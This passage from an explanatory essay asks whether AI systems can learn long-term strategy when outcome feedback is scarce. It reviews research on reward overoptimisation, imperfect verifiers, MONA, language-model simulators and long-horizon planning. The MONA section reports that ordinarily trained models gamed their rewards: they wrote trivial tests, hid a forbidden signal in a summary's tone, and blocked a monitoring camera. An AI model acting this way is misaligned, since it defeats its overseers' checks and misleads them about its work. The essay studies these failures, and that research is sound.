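where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is how far the system may move from its original behaviour. Once K reaches about ln M, the data can't support any further gain. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

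The largest possible gain grows very slowly, as the square root of a logarithm. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. The theory treats the value of each answer as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. An evaluator that generalises well might therefore need less data. Even so, the pump-maker would have few comparisons and be near the bottom of this curve, because each comparison requires the results of two long strategies.

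### Trying again until a check passes

Many evaluators only accept or reject. A programming system, for instance, can write one program after another until one passes a set of tests. If the evaluator never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks mathematical proofs, a weak model can match a strong one by trying often enough.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that generating answers until one passes a check stops working when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 20% of its attempts and a faulty program that passes the tests on 5%, and the rest fail. If it tries until a program passes, that program will be correct 20 times out of 25, or 80% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they can't raise that 80%. A model that writes correct programs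 85% of the time will therefore do better with a single attempt than the first model can with any number.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much more thorough set of tests as the ground truth. Weaker models failed more often, and when their programs did pass the original tests, a larger share were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

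They also accounted for the harm of accepting a faulty program. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts. This is because models tend to solve the easy problems in the first few attempts, and a program that passes on one of the remaining hard problems is more likely to be wrong.

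These experiments covered only programming, and for some models the best number of attempts was much higher when mistakes did little harm. The ceiling follows from simple probability and applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers. If 1% of an AI system's plans for the pump-maker would work and another 2% would fail but still win the board's approval, only one in three approved plans would work, however many the system proposed.

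### Approval in place of outcomes

If real outcomes come too late, a trainer could reward each step for how promising it looks. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turn this idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They aim to stop AI systems from learning to exploit faulty rewards over several steps, but the method also shows what happens when an overseer's foresight replaces later results.

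Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and favours the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The pump-maker's board would score the purchase of a supplier on the day the system proposed it, and training would never take account of how the purchase turned out. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only those whose steps look good to the board.

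Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments, giving both the same rewards.

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made its programs look good. MONA earned a lower score on the model's own tests, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.
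- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, without mentioning it. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
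- In a simple grid world, a program had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ended the game. With a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. With MONA, it pushed in one box.

In the grid world, the researchers calculated approval from the value function of a program that already behaved correctly, then added noise to imitate a less capable overseer. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which the program did the job without cheating, but the program had to look further ahead when the overseer's foresight was poor. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each. These experiments show that approval can guide a system when the overseer already has a fair idea of what a good step is, but not that anyone has such an idea about year two of a ten-year strategy.

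A planner might try to supply the missing foresight by simulation. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each summary and using the result as the approval. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision. They also note that judging each step by letting the AI system finish its plan in a perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An evaluator based on simulated results can find good plans the board wouldn't have foreseen, but it can also reward plans that exploit a flaw in how the results are scored.

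Approval has the opposite weakness, since an overseer may reject a good plan. In 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would have had difficulty learning this move because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it. They suggest that an overseer could approve a wider range of plans by consulting a prediction market or a team of researchers. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since the risks it guards against were still limited and it can reduce performance. MONA also can't stop a system from deceiving the overseer in a single step.

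MONA removes later outcomes from the AI system's training, but the overseer's judgment still depends on how earlier decisions turned out. For example, a director who can tell a promising acquisition from a bad one has usually learned how from past acquisitions that succeeded or failed.

### Scoring strategic advice months later

The shortage of feedback may ease with time, because much strategic advice is hard to check only at first. After six months, some of its predictions have come true or failed, and the first decisions have had visible effects. A company that offers an AI adviser could ask users after six weeks what worked, then train on their answers. If 500 firms each received a memo with 20 testable predictions, the developer would have 10,000 scored predictions within half a year.

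This would improve the adviser's short-term forecasts. Its value for choosing ten-year strategies depends on the correlation ρ between six-month and ten-year results. If both are normally distributed, the plan with the best six-month result out of 1,000 will have a ten-year result about 3.24ρ standard deviations above average. That is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.7, the same as in the example with noise of 1, and about 1.0 for a correlation of 0.3.

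Measuring ρ requires some ten-year results, but not many. With 100 completed strategies, a true correlation of 0.3 would usually produce an estimate between 0.1 and 0.5. That is far fewer than the millions of finished games from which Go programs learned, and a firm could use strategies that began a decade ago. This is the most promising way to reduce the need for long-term feedback, because most of the training can use plentiful early results, with the few late ones used to estimate how far to trust them.

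However, the correlation may not hold once a system optimises for the early result. Among ordinary firms, high profit after six months may well be a sign of good management. But an adviser trained to maximise that profit could recommend cutting maintenance and research, which would raise profit now and cause trouble in year four. Delayed scoring also rewards the adviser for what happens after each piece of advice, so it gives up some of MONA's protection in order to score advice on real outcomes.

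Developers of language models limit overoptimisation by repeatedly collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the true score, under simplifying assumptions. People can rate a new batch of answers in days, but if the results needed for each round take six months, ten rounds take five years. The new ratings would also correct only mistakes that show up within six months. For some decisions, such as which line of basic research to pursue, experts may still disagree after several years about whether the choice was good.

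## Language models as simulators for planning

The planners described so far worked with board positions, images or numerical codes, but people describe business strategies in words. The argument's fourth premise is that planning extends to tasks described this way. A language model is the obvious simulator for these tasks because it has learned from text about a huge range of situations. The pump-maker could tell the model that the firm has just bought its supplier, ask what happens over the next year, and then enter the answer along with the firm's next move.

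Researchers have used language models as simulators for planning in at least three ways. The model can describe the next situation in words, predict the effect of a click on a website, or write the rules of a game as a program. In each design, a separate procedure compares the options, unlike when a model simply reasons at length.

### Predicting the next situation in words

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, combined a language model with Monte Carlo tree search in a method called RAP. One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the planner has to rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks. The tree search works as it does in Go, but it examines each move in three steps:

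1. An ordinary program lists the legal moves from the current position.
2. The language model reads a description of the position and a move, such as picking up the orange block, and predicts what will change.
3. The planner scores the move by how probable the language model finds it and by how many of the goal's conditions the new position meets.

The researchers compared RAP with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes a plan step by step without search. The columns show the minimum number of moves needed to solve the puzzle.

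| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one correct plan in 10 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With search, a weak model did at least as well as the much stronger GPT-4, which supports the first premise. Ten ordinary attempts hardly helped, so the gain did not come just from having more attempts. But the gain shrank on longer plans. With ten rounds of search, a larger model solved 76% of four-move puzzles, 48% of eight-move ones and 9% of twelve-move ones.

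The puzzle's rules defined the legal moves and what counted as success. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the planner had no such rules. It judged each step by prompting the language model to assess whether the step was useful and by checking how often repeated answers agreed. RAP solved 48.6% of these problems, or 51.6% when it also used voting, against 46.8% for a majority vote among ten ordinary solutions. The two tasks differ in other ways, but search helped far more on the puzzle, where reliable rules defined success.

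### Imagining a click before making it

A planner for real websites can't explore by trial and error, because it can't take back a submitted order. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, which predicts the results of possible actions instead. WebDreamer repeats four steps.

1. The language model GPT-4o proposes several actions and discards those that look irrelevant.
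2. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. It rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several ratings.
4. The program carries out the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and plans again.

The researchers compared WebDreamer with a program that picks each action directly and with a tree search that tries actions on the pages themselves. The tree search has to reset the site whenever it backtracks, so it could run only in VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on sites that the researchers hosted. The other two tests had 100 and 104 tasks on live websites.

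| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search on the pages | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

WebDreamer got most of the benefit of the tree search and took three to four minutes per task instead of 12 to 16. On the live sites, it completed only 11 more tasks than direct choice in one comparison and five more in the other. The simulation seems to have caused the improvement, because only a small gain remained when the researchers removed it and had the model rate the proposed actions directly.

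The researchers trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, as a simulator. A program clicked and typed on websites more or less at random, and another model described what changed on the page. This produced 3.1 million examples, none of which recorded whether a goal was achieved. Dreamer-7B did almost as well as GPT-4o, so a simulator can learn what web actions do without feedback on success, as the second premise requires. GPT-4o still rated the imagined results.

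WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead still beat choosing actions directly, but by less. Gu and colleagues found that the language model tended to invent a helpful next click even when the imagined page had no such link. Every simulated path then looked fairly successful, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. A simulation of the pump-maker could fail in the same way if the model always invented a convenient bank loan in year two.

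### Writing the rules as a program

A program can't produce a link or a loan that its rules don't allow, so in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the simulator rather than act as one.

1. A program plays five games at random and records every position, move and result.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, reads the rules in ordinary language along with these records. It writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, calculates the next position and determines the final result.
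3. Each recorded move becomes a test. When the program fails one, Gemini receives the error message and revises the program, with a limit of 500 attempts.
4. Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished program as its world model, with 1,000 simulations per move.

In games with hidden information, such as card games, Gemini also writes a function that guesses a hidden history consistent with what the player has seen.

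The researchers tested ten games, four of which they had invented so that Gemini could not have memorised them. In the five games without hidden information, the programs predicted at least 99.9% of 10,000 new transitions correctly. The programs for four of the other five games reached at least 98%. The program for gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages, was right only about 75% of the time after all 500 attempts.

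The planner then played against Gemini, which chose its own moves, and did at least as well in nine of the ten games. But the players did not see a list of legal moves, and an illegal move forfeited the game. The detailed results for games without hidden information show how much these forfeits affected the comparison.

| Game | Planner's wins in 200 games | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
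| Chess variant | 200 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest were draws) | 0 |

The results in Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are good evidence that search improved strategy. In backgammon and the chess variant, the wins mainly show that the planner could identify legal moves. Gemini also forfeited at least 99% of its gin rummy games, so the planner won even with a faulty model. The planner itself forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against a search that used the true rules.

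Lehrach and colleagues also trained a policy for ten million steps, entirely inside the written programs. In games without hidden information, the policy usually lost to the tree search. This is further evidence for favouring search over trained skill when the model is accurate.

In backgammon, the written program predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, yet the planner lost 92% to 93% of its games against a search with the true rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It reproduced the method's success in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but concluded that accuracy on randomly played moves does not show that a program is good enough to play with. A rule that rarely applies in random games may decide games between strong players. Chess players who move at random seldom castle, for example, so five of their games might not reveal that a program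 handles castling wrongly.

The records also did not show how good an unfinished position was, so the researchers had no ground truth for the several value functions Gemini wrote. They chose among these functions by running a tournament inside the written program. The chosen function improved play in only two of the ten games. The tournament depended on games ending with a definite winner or score.

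### How accurate language models are over many steps

For tasks that nobody can write as a program, the language model itself has to predict each step. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do this in several text environments. ALFWorld simulates household chores, SciWorld simulates science experiments, TextWorld generates text adventures, and WebShop imitates an online shop. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the environment's response.

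| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

A small model trained for the task did much better than the large general ones. Some of the general models' errors were probably only differences in wording, since three examples raised GPT-5's score in SciWorld from 13% to 49%. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. The small model needed 40,000 to 70,000 recordings from each environment, and in ALFWorld and SciWorld it also received a full description of the starting situation. No such recordings or description are available for the pump market.

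To test longer plans, Li and colleagues had AI agents carry out tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 59% of the time on average, close to the 62% the agents achieved when they acted in the real environment from the start, so the simulator's errors did little harm. In WebShop, the replayed actions succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 30% when the agents acted in the real environment. An online shop's search results are varied and hard to predict, and business is more like that than like a household with a fixed set of objects.

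The simulator was trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour, so running other agents in it tests how well it handles less familiar situations. In TextWorld, GPT-4o succeeded in every simulated task and in 97% of tasks when its actions were replayed in the real environment. The weaker GPT-4o-mini also succeeded in every simulated task, but in only 69% of the replays. It succeeded 97% of the time when it acted in the real environment from the start, so the simulator had led it to rely on actions that didn't work. Several stronger agents transferred perfectly, which suggests that an unfamiliar agent is a problem only if it behaves in ways the recordings don't cover. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also notes that the benefit of training depends on how much behaviour the data cover, and cites work in which reinforcement learning made simulators more accurate than imitation alone did.

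The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls the advantage of specially trained simulators one of the field's most consistent findings. It reports that models without such training had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that the agent did not cause. Both weaknesses matter for the pump-maker, whose results depend on compound interest and on what rivals and central banks do.

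A simulator also has to remember what has happened. If the pump-maker signs a loan in year one that forbids further borrowing, its options in year six depend on that clause. *GlobeBench* tests this kind of memory by making outcomes depend on values set many turns earlier. It was published only in October 2026, and it says researchers still poorly understand how to measure a general simulator's quality.

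### Training one model to look ahead

WebDreamer calls a language model several times for every action. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a single model to do the work of those calls in one pass. Before each action, the model writes what it expects to happen and its estimated chance of success. This estimate serves as a value function written in ordinary text.

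In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that the model, when shown many examples of written look-ahead, learned to produce plausible forecasts but had little predictive skill. They call this the *format-capability gap* and propose three stages of training to close it.

1. The model trains on a huge collection of recordings of agents at work. At random points, another language model that can see the rest of the recording has inserted a summary of what comes next and an estimated chance of success.
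2. A smaller set of examples teaches the model to write its forecasts in a fixed format before it acts.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, forecasts whose keywords turn up in what actually happens, and accurate estimates of success.

The reward for an estimate *q* is

*I* − (*q* − *I*)²

where *I* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's real chance of success is 50%. If it states 80%, it receives 0.96 when it succeeds and −0.64 when it fails, or 0.16 on average. If it states 50%, it receives 0.75 or −0.25, for a higher average of 0.25. Honest estimates therefore earn more than inflated ones, as long as someone can check the answers.

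The researchers tested a model with about two billion parameters on questions that require searching Wikipedia and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The first two rows below show results before reinforcement learning.

| Training | Search questions | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings, then ordinary examples | 38.2% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary recordings, then look-ahead examples | 37.4% | 10.0% |
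| Ordinary training with reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 28.0% |
| All three look-ahead stages | 50.6% | 29.5% |

Look-ahead examples alone lowered the search score slightly and raised the mathematics score slightly, which fits the claim that imitation taught the model little foresight. After the first stage of the new training, the same kind of examples raised the search score from 39.9% to 41.8%. The complete method did best overall by a small margin. Another method that trains models to predict outcomes reached 48.4% on search and 28.6% on AIME.

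Zhang and colleagues had plenty of ground truth, because the summaries came from recordings whose futures were already known and every question had a correct answer. Training the pump-maker's model in the same way would require records of many completed strategies and a judgement of which had succeeded. A model trained only on written business plans would probably learn to sound like a strategist, much as the models in the preliminary experiments learned to sound as if they could predict.

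### Working out unknown rules by acting

In all of these tests, the system received the task's rules or goal, or had trained on similar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out what each action does, build a model of the rules and infer what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents this measure as a way to compare how efficiently people and machines learn.

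A high score on such games shows that a player can learn how an unfamiliar world works without instructions, but does not show whether the player chose its moves by simulating and comparing them. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that makes these steps explicit. The agent keeps a written description of the rules as it currently understands them, which it uses to predict the next situation and reward for each possible action.

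The games also give immediate feedback. A player that suspects a button opens a door can press it and find out. The pump-maker can test its ideas about customers by changing a price in one town, but it can only find out how a rival would respond to a takeover by attempting one.

### Checking a rule and checking a rival

The fourth premise holds up well for short tasks with reliable feedback, but each system relied on ground truth that would be harder to get for a ten-year strategy.

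| Design | What predicts the next situation | What judges it | Main ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP in Blocksworld | Language model | The goal's conditions and the model's own preferences | The puzzle's rules |
| WebDreamer | Language model | GPT-4o's ratings | Knowledge from training, and the real page after each action |
| Code world models | Written program | Result under the written rules | Rules in plain language and five recorded games |
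| Trained look-ahead | The model that also acts | Its stated chance of success | Known futures and correct answers |

Writing the rules as a program needs the least data, because a rule gives the same result every time. A single recorded move can prove the program wrong, and the error message shows where to look. The pump-maker could write programs for the parts of its business that follow fixed rules, such as its tax bill, loan repayments and factory capacity, then check them against last year's accounts.

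A single outcome can neither confirm nor refute a forecast that a rival will probably cut its prices. It would take roughly 30 comparable cases to distinguish a rival that cuts prices 60% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. The pump-maker might see two or three such cases in a decade, and the rival's managers could change in between. Forecasters can be scored across many unrelated events, but a simulator with a good average score could still be wrong about this rival.

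Minimax search avoids the problem in board games by assuming the opponent will make the strongest reply, since any weaker reply only helps the planner. That assumption is less useful in business, where a rival may prefer to start a price war, merge or avoid conflict, and where both firms can gain from the same outcome.

Lehrach and colleagues' experiments include a small version of this situation, a bargaining game in which both players can profit. In one version, the hidden information was revealed after each recorded game, and the planner beat Gemini by an average of 5.6 points when it moved first and 4.1 when it moved second. In another version, it was never revealed. The function for guessing it passed every test on the five recorded games but only 67% of tests on new ones, and the planner's lead fell to 1.1 points when it moved first and 0.05 when it moved second. The pump-maker's situation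 is like the second version, since its rivals don't publish their plans afterwards.

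## Whether skill learned on short tasks extends to long ones

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, comparing options there instead of through a separate search procedure. If this works for strategy, the pump-maker won't need a tree search or a separate simulator. It could take a model that learned to think well on problems whose answers are known quickly and apply it to one whose answer won't be known for ten years.

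### Planning in a chain of thought

A reasoning model starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, each with its own chain of thought, and the program gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each solution by how much its reward *r*ᵢ differs from the average of its group:

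advantage = *r*ᵢ − average(*r*)

Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Without that division, if two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

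Nobody scores the steps in between, so training reinforces any habit that tends to lead to correct answers, such as trying an approach, checking it, and dropping it if it fails. For the three-year plan in the first section, a chain of thought might start with price cuts, but these led to market leadership only for a firm with low costs, so the next step might be to look for a way to lower costs. The chain might then turn to buying the supplier, drop that idea because the firm has no cash, and go back to licensing the patent.

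Here the model does the job that search did in the first section, and it also proposes the moves, predicts their results and scores them. It can ignore hopeless options without a list of legal moves. However, a single error in the model can affect every step. A model that overrates acquisitions will tend to propose them, predict that they succeed and score them highly.

### What the models already know about outcomes

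Reasoning models don't show what planning can achieve without outcome feedback, because their training text already contains a lot of it in company histories, memoirs and accounts of bankruptcies. The reply to Barak and Edelman in the first section relied on what models learn from such text, and its author expected their grasp of long-term developments to keep improving even if their training tasks didn't get longer. Predicting the next word is a short task, but the right word can depend on events decades apart. A model will predict the last chapter of a company's history better if it has learned what heavy borrowing often leads to.

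This record is less useful than the pump-maker's own accounts would be. Historians usually know the outcome when they choose which decisions to describe, and they rarely list the options that managers rejected. Firms that failed early may leave no history.

Developers also pay for more direct practice. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes companies that build training environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, who writes that companies have spent billions of dollars paying doctors and other experts to write questions, answers and sample reasoning for particular skills. Patel points out that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. If language models transferred skills between tasks as easily as people do, developers would have less reason to buy this practice.

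### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence that models are managing longer tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

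In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to the January figures, the time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten doublings from 16 hours. If the January rate continued, models would reach that length in about two and a half years. But the time horizon measures how much work a task takes, not how long it takes to learn whether the work was good. A programmer can spend 16 hours on a program and test it in a minute, while the pump-maker's directors might write a strategy in a week and then wait ten years for the result. Most of METR's tasks involve software and can be scored soon after the work ends,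 so rising horizons are weak evidence of skill where feedback is slow.

The horizons also can't show how far skill extends beyond the tasks used in training, because training tasks seem to have become longer over the same period and AI companies publish little about how long they are. To measure how far skill extends, researchers need to control which tasks a model has practised.

### Joining steps together

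The arithmetic chains of Motwani and colleagues, described in the first section, allow such a test. Before the extra training, their model solved 82.79% of single problems. If success on each problem were independent, it would have solved about 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.7% of three-problem chains. It actually solved 35.06% and 20.07%. When it got the first problem right, it therefore solved the second only about 42% of the time.

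They describe the chance of still being correct after *j* problems as

*s*ⱼ = *p* · σⱼ · *s*ⱼ₋₁

where *p* is the accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is the reliability of skills needed only in a chain, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The figures above imply that σ₂ is about 0.51. Part of this loss may have another cause, because putting one problem's answer into the next can produce awkward numbers.

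Practice on single problems did little for these extra skills, raising accuracy on two-problem chains from 35.06% to 39.42%, whereas practice that included two-problem chains raised it to 56.22%. Once the model had practised joining problems, the skill extended to slightly longer chains. After training on chains of up to three, it solved 15.55% of four-problem chains, up from 6.70% before training. After training on chains of up to four, it solved 9.23% of five-problem chains, nearly as many as after the full curriculum.

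Most of the improvement on four- and five-problem chains came before the model had practised at those lengths. The training also raised the model's scores on harder mathematics tests, in the best case doubling them. But each extension added only one problem to the chain, and the model still failed on more than 90% of five-problem chains. For the pump-maker, this might mean that practice on two-year plans helps with three-year plans, which are still much shorter than ten-year ones.

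### A controlled test with invented recipes

Ordinary language models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure which long tasks it included. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on tasks they had generated. In each task, the model has to make a target item from a set of materials that includes distractions. The recipes belong to three invented settings: fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly.

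The task does not include the recipes, so the model has to recall them from training and work backwards. In one example, it has to make a Star Elixir, which requires a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. It has neither, so it recalls the recipe for a Ruby Matrix. It lacks those ingredients too, so it continues until it reaches something it can make from the materials it has. It combines those materials, observes the result, and plans again.

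The researchers varied the number of training examples of each length. Short tasks need one to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones at least nine. They then tested the models on new combinations of items, allowing eight attempts per task and up to 20 steps per attempt. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once.

| Training examples | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
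|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short and 5% of the medium ones | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| Short and medium | 98.3% | over 87% | 2.7% |
| Short, medium and 5% of the long ones | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |
| Short, medium and half of the long ones | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

A model trained only on short tasks failed at almost all longer ones, even though it could combine materials. Adding a few medium-length examples let it solve half of the medium tasks. Men and colleagues conclude that a small amount of long-horizon data activates long-horizon planning, but the effect was much weaker on the longest tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised success on long tasks by only about nine percentage points over the model trained on all the short and medium examples.

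That addition also came with a drop on medium tasks, from over 87% to 47.3%. Every run had the same number of training steps, so adding more of one kind of example can reduce practice on another, but 5% seems too little to explain such a large drop. Training runs may therefore differ for reasons other than the mix of examples, which makes the exact percentages somewhat uncertain. For medium tasks, the difference between no examples and a few is large enough to be credible despite this uncertainty.

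A model trained to write out a plan before each action, stating the recipe and checking its materials, succeeded more often than one trained to predict the action directly. Its average success rate was 9.4 percentage points higher on short tasks, 39.3 on medium ones and 45.8 on long ones. The direct model learned faster at first but stopped improving earlier. The planning model's advantage is good evidence for the fourth premise, because that model was using text to simulate the effects of its actions. It still needed long training examples to do so over many steps.

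### Practice after a poor start

The pump-maker's records contain bad decisions as well as good ones. To imitate this, Men and colleagues mixed two kinds of reasoning into the initial training. In one, the model works out which ingredients it needs, and in the other, it picks materials without a plan and often produces nothing. When half of the reasoning patterns were the unplanned kind, average success across the three lengths fell from 79.3% to 26.1%, and success on long tasks fell below 1%.

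They then trained the models further, with a reward only for making the target item. This training used only the fantasy alchemy setting, while the tests covered all three settings. The table shows average success across short, medium and long tasks.

| Reasoning in initial training | Before practice | After short tasks | After medium tasks | After long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four good patterns | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
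| Four good, four bad | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Four good, eight bad | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% |

In the second row, practice on short tasks gave most of the benefit of practice on longer ones and also carried over to other settings. In the third row, only short tasks helped, because the model almost never completed a longer one and so received almost no rewards. Fu and colleagues report a similar failure on extremely hard mathematics problems, where rewards for final answers brought no progress but rewards for segments of a reference solution did.

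Men and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing *planning patterns*, which are general habits such as checking which ingredients are missing, from *planning knowledge*, which includes particular recipes. If a model has already learned a good pattern, practice can make the model use it more often, and the pattern helps with tasks of any length. Practice was much less effective at adding knowledge.

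If language models work the same way, quick feedback on programming could make a model more likely to check its plans for the pump-maker, but it probably couldn't teach the model how competitors respond to a takeover. The analogy is limited because each recipe always gives the same result and a failed combination does no lasting harm.

### What a general agent has to know

These experiments do not show whether a system could become good at long tasks without learning how its world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, it could not.

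The analysis covers an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of success on every such goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. With δ = 0.2, it must succeed at least 80% as often as a perfect agent would.

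The theorem says that the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct a world model. If *P* is the true probability that an action in one situation leads to another, and *P̂* is the reconstructed probability, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sales visit wins an order. The observer offers the agent a choice between winning at most *k* orders in 50 visits and winning more than *k*, each requiring a different first action. The agent's first action then shows which goal it considers easier. If the agent switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" as *k* rises to about 15, the chance of an order must be near 15/50, or 30%. The observer made no visits, so this information must have been in the agent's policy.

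If an event has a true probability of 50%, an agent that never fails on goals of 51 steps must contain a model that estimates this probability to within 10 percentage points. The same limit applies to an agent with δ = 0.9, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it does so on goals of 501 steps. An agent that is competent on long goals therefore needs an accurate model, even if it often fails.

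The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 1% and the agent is perfect on goals of 51 steps, the bound is about two percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as three times as likely as it is. For the pump-maker, permanent ruin is one such event, and even a small error in its probability matters a great deal.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent cares only about the result of its next action, even perfect choices reveal no limits on any of these probabilities. To pick the sales visit more likely to win an order, an agent needs to know which visit is better, but not whether the chances are 2% and 1% or 90% and 80%. It would need the actual figures to decide whether to rely on sales visits for a decade.

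This exception to the theorem concerns what an agent's choices reveal when its goals end after one step, so it doesn't settle what a language model learns about long-term dynamics from predicting the next word. The model produces only one word at a time, but it learns the probabilities for that word from text about long sequences of events.

### What the theorem means for training

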